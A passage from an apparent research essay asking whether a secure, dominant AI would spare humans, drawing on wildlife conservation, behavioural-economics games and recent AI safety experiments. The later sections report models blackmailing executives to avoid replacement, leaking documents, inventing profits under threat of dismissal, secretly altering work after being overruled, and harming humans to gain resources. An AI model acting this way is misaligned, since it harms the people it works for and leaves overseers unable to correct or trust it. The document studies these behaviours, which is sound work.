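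Official attitudes changed in the 1960s, when the Park Service began to value predators. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, and the government released 41 wolves in Yellowstone from 1995 to 1997. People became kinder once the danger was over, as the claim predicts, but they had kept killing wolves even as the animals became scarce, until almost none were left. The wolves came back about half a century later because people had new ideas about nature. An AI that dealt with a human threat in this way would have no people left to treat kindly unless it had kept a few alive somewhere else.

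Most of the people who wanted wolves back did not keep sheep or cattle, and they are still arguing with the people who do. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the Interior Secretary to consider ending federal protection for gray wolves (Center for Biological Diversity, *Trump Issues Executive Order in Effort to Strip Protections*, 2026). Ending protection would let ranchers kill wolves that threaten their animals, and the decision was still pending in late November (George-Griffin, *Gray wolves could soon be removed from endangered species list*, 2026).

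Bolster and Aldhous (2026) show in *Trump Targets Big Bad Wolves* that ranchers support the change even though wolves kill few cattle. They also report that lifting tariffs on foreign beef is hurting ranchers' incomes. A dead calf is a loss to its owner, but wolves do not threaten human power. A secure agent can still find the weak a nuisance, and people have often killed animals for that reason alone.

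### Animals nobody set out to harm

People have done much of the damage to wildlife without wanting anything from the animals. Wild mammals have declined by 85 per cent since the rise of humans, according to Our World in Data. Hunting caused part of this decline, especially in the distant past, but farmers also clear forests because they want the land, and they are usually indifferent to the animals living there. Farms now cover almost half of the world's habitable land.

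The best-known measure of recent losses is the World Wildlife Fund's Living Planet Index, which fell by 73 per cent between 1970 and 2020. The decline is real, but reading this figure as the share of wild animals lost exaggerates it. The index averages the proportional change in each population, so small populations count as much as large ones. If one population stays at 100 animals and another falls from 10 to 1, the number of animals drops by only 8 per cent, but the index, which uses a geometric mean, drops by 68 per cent.

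Kindness to one animal can harm another that people are indifferent to. Messinger and Trembath mention that palm oil, which goes into margarine and cosmetics as whale oil once did, created a new environmental problem. To plant oil palms, growers in Borneo and Sumatra cleared rainforest where orangutans lived. Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, to hunting as well as deforestation.

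Being ignored by a stronger species is safe only when that species isn't remaking the place where you live. Some optimists count indifference among the peaceful ways species live together, because people ignore most sea creatures without harming them. That was roughly true while people were weak. People still ignore plankton, but they now burn enough fuel to warm the oceans and make them more acidic. An ambitious AI would remake the place where humans live, so its indifference would not keep them safe.

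### What people give up for animals

However, people also do a lot to help animals that are of no use to them. Governments protect about 17 per cent of the world's land, though they have tended to choose land that was in little demand. In 2009 Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff compared protected areas in 147 countries with the rest of each country's land, and found that in most countries the protected areas were higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities.

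The Paulson Institute and its partners estimated that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion on protecting biodiversity in 2019. American federal and state agencies spent about $1.2 billion on endangered species in 2020, roughly half of it on salmon and steelhead trout, which people like to catch. The federal programme for wild horses and burros had a budget of $39.6 million in 2005, according to Kilby.

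| Spending | Amount in the year | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| US programme for wild horses and burros, 2005 | $39.6 million | 0.0003% |
| US agencies on endangered species, 2020 | about $1.2 billion | 0.006% |
| World spending on biodiversity, 2019 | $124–143 billion | about 0.15% of world income |
| Americans on their pets, 2024 | about $150 billion | 0.5% |

All of these are far below the 1.78 per cent that Britain gave up each year to end the slave trade. The table also leaves out government subsidies that damage nature, mainly for farming, forestry and fishing. The Paulson Institute and its partners put these at between $274 billion and $542 billion a year, about two to four times what the world spent on protecting nature.

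Still, a patient AI might give up only a billionth of its resources by sparing humans, and the smallest share in the table is about 3,000 times that. This supports Christiano's inference from people's concern for weaker beings, since an AI that cared about people as much as Americans care about wild horses would readily give up enough to keep them alive. The treatment of the horses themselves is less encouraging. The government had promised to keep for life any that nobody would adopt, but in December 2004 Congress let it sell them without conditions to save money.

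Americans spend more than a hundred times as much on pets as their government agencies spend on endangered species. Pets are the best argument for Minsky's hope that computers might keep us as pets, because people spend a lot looking after them and grieve when they die. But people choose which animals to keep as pets, and they slaughter well over a billion pigs a year even though pigs are about as clever as dogs.

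### Gorillas, owls and the price of protection

Most of this fits a simple pattern, in which people often protect animals when they give up little by doing so, and rarely when using them is profitable. The pattern would be good news for humans if an AI gave up little by sparing them and had no use for them, but bad news if it wanted the Earth for something else. Cases that seem to contradict the pattern are a useful test of it.

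Mountain gorillas, the best known, live in two small areas of forest in Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In one of these areas, the Virunga mountains, their number fell to about 250 in 1981 and had risen to 604 by 2016. Rangers guard many of the groups every day, and vets treat the injured. Grauer's gorillas, nearby in eastern Congo, fell from about 17,000 in the mid-1990s to fewer than 7,000 on recent estimates, as war, mining and hunting spread through their forest. Western lowland gorillas are far more numerous but are also declining.

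Live mountain gorillas bring in a lot of money, because tourists pay up to $1,500 each to spend an hour with them in Rwanda. That explains their protection better than affection does, since people do not love them that much more than other gorillas. Olson's stationary bandit protects the people he taxes for the same reason. The gorillas' protection also came partly at the expense of people with little power. In 1991 Uganda turned one of the gorillas' forests into a national park and evicted the Batwa, who had hunted and gathered there for generations. So although the gorillas' recovery is a splendid achievement, it still fits the pattern.

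The northern spotted owl is a better exception. It lives in old forests in the American northwest that were extremely valuable as timber. After the government listed the owl as threatened in 1990, logging on federal land in its range fell by roughly four-fifths, and loggers lost their jobs. The Endangered Species Act saved the owl's forest even though nobody was making money from the owl. Congress had passed the Act almost unanimously in 1973, when probably few members expected it to stop much logging. Courts then held the government to that commitment, as they did with the tribes' fishing treaties.

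Promises to protect animals do not always hold. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped work on a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because the Endangered Species Act protected the snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger. Congress exempted the dam from the law the next year, and the builders finished it. The darter survived only because biologists had moved some to other rivers and found more elsewhere. A dominant AI could exempt itself from any promise just as easily, unless it cared about keeping it.

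India is the largest exception. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in 2021, 39 per cent of Indian adults described themselves as vegetarian, which implies several hundred million people. Many avoid meat because their religion teaches them not to harm animals, though ideas of purity and caste also play a part, and India still produces a great deal of milk, eggs and chicken. Still, vegetarianism on this scale shows that a powerful species can refrain from a profitable use of a weaker one for many centuries. India is also much poorer than the countries that eat the most meat, so neither wealth nor security can explain its restraint.

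## Experiments and surveys on security, power and kindness in people

A good deal of research suggests that people become kinder to outsiders when they feel safe. This is the best scholarly support for the idea that a secure AI would become benign, so it matters what kind of kindness the research found and what produced it.

### Morality as flea armour

The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), start with the example of the water flea. Some water fleas grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea and takes energy to grow, so it would be wasted in safe water.

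Buchanan and Powell think that human hostility to outsiders develops in much the same way. People become "exclusivist" when they grow up among signs that, in prehistoric times, were associated with danger from other groups, such as attacks, competition for scarce resources and infectious disease. But a group that treats every stranger as an enemy loses trading partners, marriage partners and allies, so natural selection would have favoured people who were hostile in dangerous places and friendlier in safe ones. The hostility varies in degree, and culture influences how strong it is.

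On this theory, a morality that includes outsiders is a "luxury good", likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped harsh conditions. The evidence given for the theory includes psychology experiments in which signs of disease, scarcity or physical danger make people more fearful, angry or disgusted towards other groups. Countries with more infectious disease also tend to be more xenophobic. Chimpanzees, whose food is scattered and scarce, often raid and kill their neighbours, while bonobos have plenty of food and are fairly peaceful.

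In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. People from societies with developed markets offer strangers fairer shares than people from societies without them do.

None of this evidence is decisive. Countries with a lot of disease also tend to have weak courts and corrupt police, which could also make people wary of strangers. In the ultimatum game, people may make fair offers out of kindness or just to avoid refusal. The dictator game removes that doubt because the other person cannot refuse, but its results conflict. *Social preferences across different populations* notes that offers in both games are higher where markets are more developed, but that a large review by the economist Christoph Engel found that dictators in less developed societies gave more.

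People can feel threatened by strangers who pose no danger. In prehistory, trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while avoiding a harmless one meant only a lost opportunity, so people evolved to err on the side of fear. Leaders can exploit this fear. Buchanan and Powell describe a Nazi manual that told schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades.

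The theory gives less support to hopes for a benign dominant AI than it first seems to. Buchanan and Powell say that security makes an inclusive morality possible but does not guarantee one. Early humans who faced no threat from outsiders probably treated them according to self-interest. To develop a more inclusive morality, people also needed reasons to cooperate, such as trade, and new moral ideas. A dominant AI would be secure, but it might have no use for trade with humans and no interest in those ideas.

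Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, raises a different objection to Buchanan and Powell, who argue against the pessimistic view that evolution has left people unable to care much about outsiders. He says they have conceded the pessimists' main point, because if concern for outsiders depends on peace and prosperity, it will be missing in poor and violent places, where minorities most need it. He would rather rely on institutions that make people cooperate regardless of how they feel.

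The same problem would arise in an AI takeover. People would most need an AI's kindness while it was fighting them for control, which is when it would be under threat. Sauer's remedy would not help them once the AI had won, since no institution could constrain it.

### Inglehart's surveys

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used opinion surveys for nearly fifty years to study the effects of security. He argued that people value most what is scarce, and that the conditions of their youth largely set their priorities for life. In 1970 he asked people in six West European countries to choose their two most important goals from a list of four: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. Among the oldest, who had lived through two world wars and the Depression, those who chose order and prices outnumbered those who chose the other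 pair by more than ten to one. Among the youngest, who had grown up after 1945, the two groups were about equal.

Inglehart's later surveys followed the same generations for decades and found that their priorities changed little, which suggests that people don't simply worry more about order as they age. The World Values Survey, which he led for many years, also found that people in rich and safe countries were generally more willing to accept foreigners and gay people as neighbours.

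It is hard to tell whether security caused the difference in values, though, because younger Europeans were also better educated. Inglehart's list of goals also mentioned prices but not jobs, and critics showed that when inflation fell and unemployment rose, more people seemed to have stopped caring about material things. Cause may also run the other way, with tolerance helping to make countries rich. In 2018 Damian Ruck, Alexander Bentley and Daniel Lawson used the surveys to reconstruct the values of successive generations over a century, and found that tolerance of individual rights predicted later economic growth.

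Inglehart and two colleagues thought they had found a natural experiment in Iraq. In 2004, the year after the American-led invasion, Iraqis rejected foreigners as neighbours at a rate seen almost nowhere else. That fits the theory, but Iraqis could have objected to foreigners because of the invasion alone.

Even if security does cause tolerance, the people in these surveys were secure without being dominant. Courts, police and pensions protected them, and the same courts could punish them for harming a neighbour. They also gave up little by accepting a foreigner next door. When kindness would have meant giving up something they enjoyed, such as meat, people in rich countries were much less kind.

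### Striking first

A simple game can separate fear from everything else that comes with poverty or war, which surveys cannot do. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave each of two strangers 1,500 yen and a button on a computer screen. If neither pressed their button within a minute, both kept their money. The first player to press paid 100 yen, destroyed 1,000 yen of the other's money and disabled the other's button.

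Pressing never earns anything, so the only sensible reason to press is the fear that the other player will. Suppose a player thinks the other will press with probability *p*, and that if both press, each is equally likely to be faster. The average results in yen are

pressing: 1,400 − 450*p*

waiting: 1,500 − 1,000*p*

Pressing is better if *p* is more than about 0.18. Half of the players in the first experiment pressed, so the suspicious players were right, but the players' suspicion of each other had created a conflict that nobody had any reason to start.

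The most important result came from a version in which only one player had a working button and so was completely safe. Only one of the 26 players in that position pressed it. With so few players, the true rate could be as high as 20 per cent, but that is still far below half.

In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) repeated the two-button version with 176 Japanese students. An attack now destroyed only half of a 1,000-yen stake, so pressing made sense only if *p* was above a third. The attack rate was 19 per cent. Players who pressed rated their worry about their partner pressing first at 5.5 out of 7 on average, against 3.7 for the others. Only five students said they would be happier with a successful attack than with peace. These answers support the original explanation, but the study did not repeat the one-button version, so the most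 relevant finding still depends on 26 people.

The researchers had also grouped players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Players attacked their own group and the other group at exactly the same rate. With real groups, however, Gries reports in *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict* that Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots.

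Players attacked more often when they outnumbered their opponent than when they were outnumbered. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, compared individuals with groups of three who discussed what to do. Judging by the test statistics, 36 of the 50 groups facing one person attacked, compared with 17 of the 50 individuals facing a group. The groups were not really stronger, since one person's button could hurt all three members. Mifune and colleagues suggest that the groups may have feared this larger joint loss, or may have wrongly assumed that a lone opponent would be frightened enough to strike. An AI much stronger than humans but not yet safe from them could reason in the same way.

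These games isolate the effect of fear and show that removing it can prevent a lot of harm. But attacking lost the player money in every version, so a safe player who cared only about money would also have left the button alone. Restraint in the one-button version is therefore not evidence of kindness. There is also some evidence against the general pattern, since the 2017 paper mentions a study of a different game in which players were more willing to harm another group when it could not retaliate.

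### When dictators can take

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide some money with a stranger who has no say. The dictator has nothing to fear from the stranger but gains by keeping more. Across the more than 600 versions of the game covered by Engel's 2011 review, dictators gave away about 28 per cent on average, and just over a third gave nothing. Most versions let the dictator give money to the stranger but not take any, which weakens the results as evidence that people are fairly kind to those at their mercy.

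In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), List let some dictators take money as well as give it. Each dictator had $10 and each recipient had $5. In the ordinary version, dictators could give up to $5. They could also take $1 in a second version and up to $5 in a third. In a fourth, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. *Give and Take in Dictator Games* (Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2012) describes similar games played online by Danish adults. The dictator had 200 kroner and the recipient had 100 (about $17).

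| Version | Number of dictators | Share who gave something | Average change for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| List: give only | 24 | 71% | +$1.33 |
| List: give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | +$0.33 |
| List: give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| List: the same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |
| Cappelen and colleagues: give only | 111 | 74% | +29 kroner |
| Cappelen and colleagues: give or take | 109 | 34% | −21 kroner |
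| Cappelen and colleagues: give only, earned money | 106 | 71% | +31 kroner |
| Cappelen and colleagues: give or take, earned money | 104 | 36% | −24 kroner |

When dictators could also take money from the stranger, most of those who would otherwise have been givers either gave nothing or took some. The option to take should not have mattered to them if they gave because they cared how much the stranger ended up with. Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar effect when dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two.

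This result has held up well. Engel's review found that a taking option had no significant effect, but Zhang and Ortmann rechecked his data in 2014 and found that the option clearly reduces giving. They found his results robust, with this one important exception, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications.

List suggests that dictators in the ordinary game feel strong pressure to give because giving nothing is the most selfish option they have. When they can also take from the other player, giving nothing looks quite decent. Cappelen and colleagues likewise think that dictators may want to show that they are not entirely selfish, or may be following a social norm that changes with the options. If so, much of the generosity in Engel's average depends on the experimenter not letting dictators take, a restriction nobody would impose on a dominant AI.

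However, most dictators who had the option to take did not take everything, as an indifferent agent would have. No more than half of List's dictators took the full $5. When both players had earned their money, two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 of 47 took anything. This suggests some respect for other people's property, though the Danish dictators took about as much whether or not the money had been earned.

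The dictators also faced a much harder choice than a patient AI would. One of List's dictators who took nothing gave up a third of the $15 he could have had, while an AI might have to give up only a billionth of its resources to spare humans. A billionth of $15 is about a millionth of a cent, and surely almost anyone would give that up to avoid taking money from a stranger. But in a 2002 experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, nearly a quarter of the subjects kept everything even when each token was worth three times as much to the other person.

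### Insecure bosses

Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen reported in 2009 that power makes people aggressive mainly when they feel incompetent. In one experiment, participants recalled having or lacking power, and feeling competent or incompetent, then chose how loud a noise to use to punish a stranger's mistakes. People who had recalled both power and incompetence chose the loudest noise. In another experiment, flattering people about their leadership eliminated the extra aggression.

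Other researchers have linked harsh behaviour to positions that are unstable or that bring power without respect. All these findings fit the claim that security makes the powerful gentler. But Fast and Chen studied fear of looking inadequate, and their participants gained nothing from the noise, whereas a boss who feels competent may still cut wages to save money.

Research on power has a mixed replication record. In a well-known 2006 study, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw an E on their own foreheads. Those who had recalled having power were almost three times as likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at seeing others' points of view, which would contribute to indifference. But FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* records that Many Labs 3, a large project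 that repeated psychology experiments at many universities, found no evidence that power affects perspective-taking. Fast and Chen also relied partly on asking people to recall having power, so their results deserve some caution too.

Another distinction, which may matter more for AI, is between social power, or influence over others, and personal power, or freedom from others' influence. Joris Lammers and two colleagues studied the two separately. One of the colleagues, Diederik Stapel, later admitted inventing data in other studies, which made an independent check especially useful. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* used 295 people instead of the original 113 and confirmed only part of the result, finding that people with social power stereotyped others less than people with personal power did. Perhaps this is because being in charge of people makes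 someone feel responsible for them in a way that not needing them does not. A dominant AI would have both kinds of power, and this experiment cannot show which would matter more.

Power may bring out what people already care about. In a 2001 study by Chen and two other psychologists, students sat in either a professor's chair or a visitor's chair and divided tasks with another person. In the professor's chair, students who tended to look after others took on more of the work, and students who kept count of favours took on less. Other studies using such subtle cues have often failed to replicate. But the result agrees with the Bit Universe, where removing a threat helped humans only if the agent already valued them enough.

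### Would an AI inherit any of this?

The lesson of the pre-emptive strike games should apply to AI, because it does not depend on biology. Any agent that wants to keep its resources and expects an attack has a reason to strike first. If it has nothing to fear and would lose something by attacking, it has no reason to strike. But by the same reasoning, an agent that cares only about its own resources would take everything in the dictator game. Many people did not, because of some human trait that an AI would have to acquire.

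An AI might learn human reactions to security and power from human writing. Language models learn to predict enormous amounts of text, in which frightened people lash out, safe people relax, and decent people feel ashamed of robbing a stranger. Developers then train the model further to play a helpful character, which might well keep these reactions. Researchers have begun to test this by having models play the same games used in experiments on people. Developers can also train a model directly to be generous, whereas human generosity evolved without anyone intending it.

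Reasoning could help as well. People came to care about animals and severely disabled people, who can offer them little in return. Buchanan and Powell attribute this partly to what they call "open-ended normativity", the capacity to state the norms one has been following and then criticise and revise them. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), reviewing *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, think the book gives too much weight to explicit reasoning and too little to gradual cultural evolution. Language models can discuss and criticise norms, but that may not help people if an AI has no concern for them to begin with.

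There are good reasons to doubt that the human response would carry over to an AI. A system can predict how a frightened or generous person would act without having those reactions itself, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer. Further training that rewards success at tasks might gradually remove what the system had learned from human writing. An AI that did absorb human morality would also absorb the human habit of taking when taking is allowed. It might even count other AIs as its own group and humans as outsiders.

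Security should make an AI less likely to attack out of fear, whatever its origins, but whether it would also be kind depends on its training. Even an AI that responded to security as people do might not become kind once it was safe. Buchanan and Powell think that how guarded or generous people are is set while they are growing up, and Inglehart found that generations who grew up in hard times kept their priorities long after life had become safe. An AI's formative period would come before it took over, while humans could still switch it off. If it learned to see them as a threat then, it might continue to do so long after they had stopped being one.

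## Tests of how current AI systems act under threat, scarcity and power

Humans can still switch off today's AI systems, and researchers can observe how the systems react to that prospect. Since 2025, several teams have placed language models in fictional situations that vary how threatened, needy or powerful the model is. None of these models is dominant or secure, but experimenters can remove one motive for harm and leave the others in place, which rarely happens in historical cases.

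### Replacement and conflicting goals

The clearest comparison comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Sixteen models from several developers each played an email assistant at a fictional company. In some versions, the model read that the company would replace it that day. In some, it had a goal, such as serving American interests, that the company was about to abandon. The researchers wrote the stories so that a harmful act seemed to be the model's only way to protect itself or its goal. Depending on the story, it could blackmail an executive or leak secret documents to a rival firm.

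Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model. Averaging its published rates across the 16 models gives these figures:

| What the model faced | Harmful act | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement and a goal conflict | Blackmail | 62% | 0–96% |
| Replacement only | Blackmail | 33% | 0–86% |
| A goal conflict only | Leaking | 60% | 4–100% |
| Neither | Either | Almost 0% | 0–1% |

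The leaks are the hardest result to reconcile with the claim that security makes an AI benign. In the story, the company was guaranteed not to shut the model down or restrict it, and leaking would not have increased the model's influence at the company. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed anyone when replacement was the only problem, but it leaked documents in 99 of 100 runs to serve its goal.

Blackmail and leaking are different acts, so the averages don't show how much difference the threat made. Anthropic gives a direct comparison for one model, Claude Opus 4, which leaked in 96 per cent of runs when it faced both replacement and a goal conflict, and in 57 per cent when it faced only the goal conflict. Removing the threat of replacement reduced leaking considerably, but more than half of it remained.

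When the models faced neither problem, the only misbehavior was a single leak by one model. This supports Pinker's view that an AI need not have any inborn wish to hurt people. It is weaker evidence that the models aren't indifferent to people, because behaving well in that version didn't require them to give anything up.

How often the model leaked depended heavily on its goal. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the leaking story, with no threat of replacement. It leaked in 84 per cent of runs when its goal was to protect individual autonomy, and in 2 per cent when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

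The wording of the instructions mattered too. Zvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, reports a critic's test suggesting that the self-preserving behaviour depended on one line in the model's instructions. In *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, smaller models blackmailed in 0 to 28 per cent of runs. Adding three lines that encouraged the use of all available information, including personal information, raised the rate from 18 to 68 per cent for one model and from 28 to 61 per cent for another. Anthropic's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often models would do this in ordinary use, although real companies will also write careless instructions. Anthropic knew of no real case when it published the figures.

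*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the threat gradually. Four models kept a company's accounts under a rule that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported honestly in two profitable years. Three years of losses followed, and in the third, the models invented profits in 40 to 80 per cent of runs. Fear of dismissal could explain the false reports, but so could the losses themselves, since the models had no bad news to hide in the profitable years. Separating these explanations would require a test in which a model reports losses without any risk of dismissal.

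Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models a thousand written dilemmas that set self-preservation against ethics. Each model had to write one thought for users to see and another to keep hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 1 per cent of its public thoughts and 93 per cent of its hidden ones. The gap may reveal a concealed motive, but a model could also take the request for two thoughts as a request to play a hypocrite. One version of the Qwen model did the reverse, choosing harm in 25 per cent of public thoughts and 1 per cent of hidden ones. That result is hard to explain as a concealed wish to survive.

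Self-preservation bias appears even in tests without a dramatic scenario. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested showed this bias when judging their own replacement, particularly if the successor was only slightly better. The least biased, a Claude Sonnet model, showed it in 3.5 per cent of cases.

### What changed in newer models

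Anthropic has since nearly eliminated the blackmail in its own models without making them any safer from replacement. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem mainly to the older models having learned good conduct almost entirely from ordinary chat. When given tools and an unfamiliar role, they seem to have treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and done what AIs in such stories do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

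The researchers then trained models on documents about the character they wanted Claude to have and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. In one experiment this reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas worked even better, reducing misconduct in the test scenarios to almost nothing. The threat of replacement had not changed, so an AI that feels threatened need not do harm. That is good news for people living in the period before an AI is secure, but it doesn't support the argument that security is what makes an AI benign.

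A good score can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Anthropic, quoted by Willison, decided to withhold full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognised the tests. *From 8B to Frontier* reran the scenarios on newer models, and a discussion of it raises the same doubt about GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

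Newer models still act against instructions for other reasons. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked twelve of them to help with a fictional experiment on another AI. In the story, the model had objected that the experiment would remove the other AI's ability to withdraw consent, and its managers had overruled it. Nobody threatened to replace the model. The models blocked or altered the work without permission in about 100 of 240 runs. Most did so openly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11.

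The models had nothing obvious to fear or gain here. They seem to have acted out of concern for the other AI, or to have played a character who acted that way. Whether that counts as harm depends on who was right about the experiment. But a dominant AI that cared more about other AIs than about people could override people for the same reason, and being secure would make that easier. Lynch and colleagues caution that they searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and that 20 runs are too few to rank the models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test.

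### Starving agents and well-fed ones

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language model agents in a simulated world where they had to find food. Each agent could move, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. Nobody told the agents to survive. When food was plentiful, they often shared it, though some GPT-4o agents occasionally attacked others.

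The researchers then placed two nearly starving agents side by side in a world with no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. Scarcity seemed to make some models far more violent, as we would expect if the claim were true.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. All are multiples of one-sixth, so each model probably had only six trials, and a model that never attacked in six trials could still have a true rate above 40 per cent. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 to 17 per cent. The models also did not consistently try to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed to stay alive in half of its trials, but when told to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly poison zone, it walked into the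 poison every time.

A later simulation comes closer to testing the claim, because the potential victims are human and some of the agents have more than they need. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns, and each copy needs 12.5 units of power to do so. They can draw on a small shared battery. They can also take 10 units at a time from a grid that supplies hospitals and homes, although they are told that this is forbidden and directly harms humans.

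In the scarce condition, each agent starts with 10 units, and the battery holds exactly enough to save all four if they share it fairly. In the plentiful condition, each starts with 30 units and can survive by doing nothing.

| Model | Times it took from the grid per run, when power was scarce | When power was plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 24.7 |
| o4-mini | 34.2 | 26.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.3 | 19.7 |
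| GPT-4o-mini | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average of all 11 models tested | 14.4 | 11.2 |

When power was plentiful, the harm was only about a fifth lower on average. It varied far more between models than between scarcity and plenty. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever took power from the grid, even though fewer than half of its agents survived when power was scarce. o4-mini took from the grid more often when it needed nothing than GPT-4o-mini did when it was short of power.

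This is the strongest experimental evidence in this area against the idea that the strong harm the weak only when they need to. Its serious weakness is that the instructions made survival the agent's primary goal, so a model could easily have treated more power as a higher score. Some agents also failed to notice that they were safe. In one published run, a Gemini agent on its fifth turn called 16 units "dangerously low" and acted on that belief, though 16 was more than enough to reach the end.

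Mohammadi and Yavari also tried simulating a conscience in the agents. They added a message to an agent's next instructions saying that it felt guilty if it had taken from the grid, or a message about satisfaction if it had cooperated. Gemini 2.0 Flash took from the grid 8.2 times per run with these messages when power was scarce, compared with 24.7 times without them when power was plentiful, so the messages protected the fictional hospitals better than abundance did.

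### Kings, managers and dictators

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent power over three others, all copies of the same model. The four agents shared a $120 fund. In each of 12 rounds they took money out, and the remainder doubled, up to $120. If less than $12 remained, the fund collapsed. When all four agents were equal, most models kept the fund going. Borah then let one agent, the "boss", choose last. A "king" could also take everything the others had left, and in the final version could lie to them about how much there was.

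Across 11 models, the share of runs in which the fund lasted all 12 rounds fell by an average of 34.5 per cent under a boss, 72.7 per cent under a king and 87.3 per cent under a king who could lie. The effect of power was clearest with GPT-5, which kept the fund going in all five runs as a boss who could take no more than $30 a round, but failed in all five as a king with no such limit.

Nobody could punish or depose these kings, so they had no weaker agent to fear. Their greed also lowered their own scores. An agent's score in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left. If all four agents take $15, $60 remains, the king scores 5 + 15 = 20, and the fund doubles back to $120. Repeating this for 12 rounds gives the king 240. A king who takes all $75 left by the other three in the first round scores 25 in total, because the game ends there.

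Olson's stationary bandit would not make that mistake. Most of the models could have avoided it too, since they did well when Borah tested them separately on how the fund grew and how to get the most from it over several rounds. So self-interest may fail to restrain a ruler even when the ruler could work out that taking less now would bring in more over time. In contrast, GPT-4o kept the fund going in every run as an honest king. But it took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last, when there was no future income to protect, as Olson would have predicted. A superintelligence would presumably rule more like GPT-4o than like the less competent models.

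Models can also be harsh when they manage other models. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* put models in charge of a subordinate model. In one version of the test, two Anthropic models threatened the subordinate's existence in one of 60 conversations, while four models from other developers did so in 89 of 120. This large gap suggests that power does not affect all language models in the same way, and that the effect depends heavily on their training.

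Subordinate models may offer little resistance. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that models in low-status roles complied more often with harmful requests. If that held for a group of AIs ruling over humans, dissent within the group would be a weaker protection than it was in Britain's campaign against slavery.

The dictator game removes fear altogether, but evidence on how language models play it is limited. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that none of the models tested gave money the way people do. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) warns that slight changes in wording significantly affect models' decisions. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering gave more after researchers induced sadness in them, as people do when sad.

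In *Sparks of Rationality*, the model could give the other player any amount from nothing to the whole sum, but could not take anything from them. The option to take made human players far less generous, so a model that gives away half its money in this game might still take the other player's money if it were allowed to.

### What models say about animals

Researchers can use questions about animals to test how models regard beings much weaker than themselves, or at least weaker than the humans whose writing they learned from. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tests models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as things for people to use, more than half of them about animals raised for meat. Many are deliberately ordinary, such as a remark about how durable a new pair of buffalo-hide boots is. The models were asked whether each statement discriminates against animals and whether it is morally wrong.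 They recognised the discrimination much more often than they judged it wrong.

This fits the idea that models absorb human habits along with human morality. Most people who buy leather boots don't fear or hate buffalo, and most of what they write about boots doesn't mention the animal. But a model that shares the usual human view of animals also holds that humans matter much more, so its attitude to buffalo doesn't necessarily predict its attitude to us. The test also measures only opinions. Most people who say factory farming is wrong still eat meat, and a model's actions could be just as inconsistent with its stated views.

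### From weak systems to dominant ones

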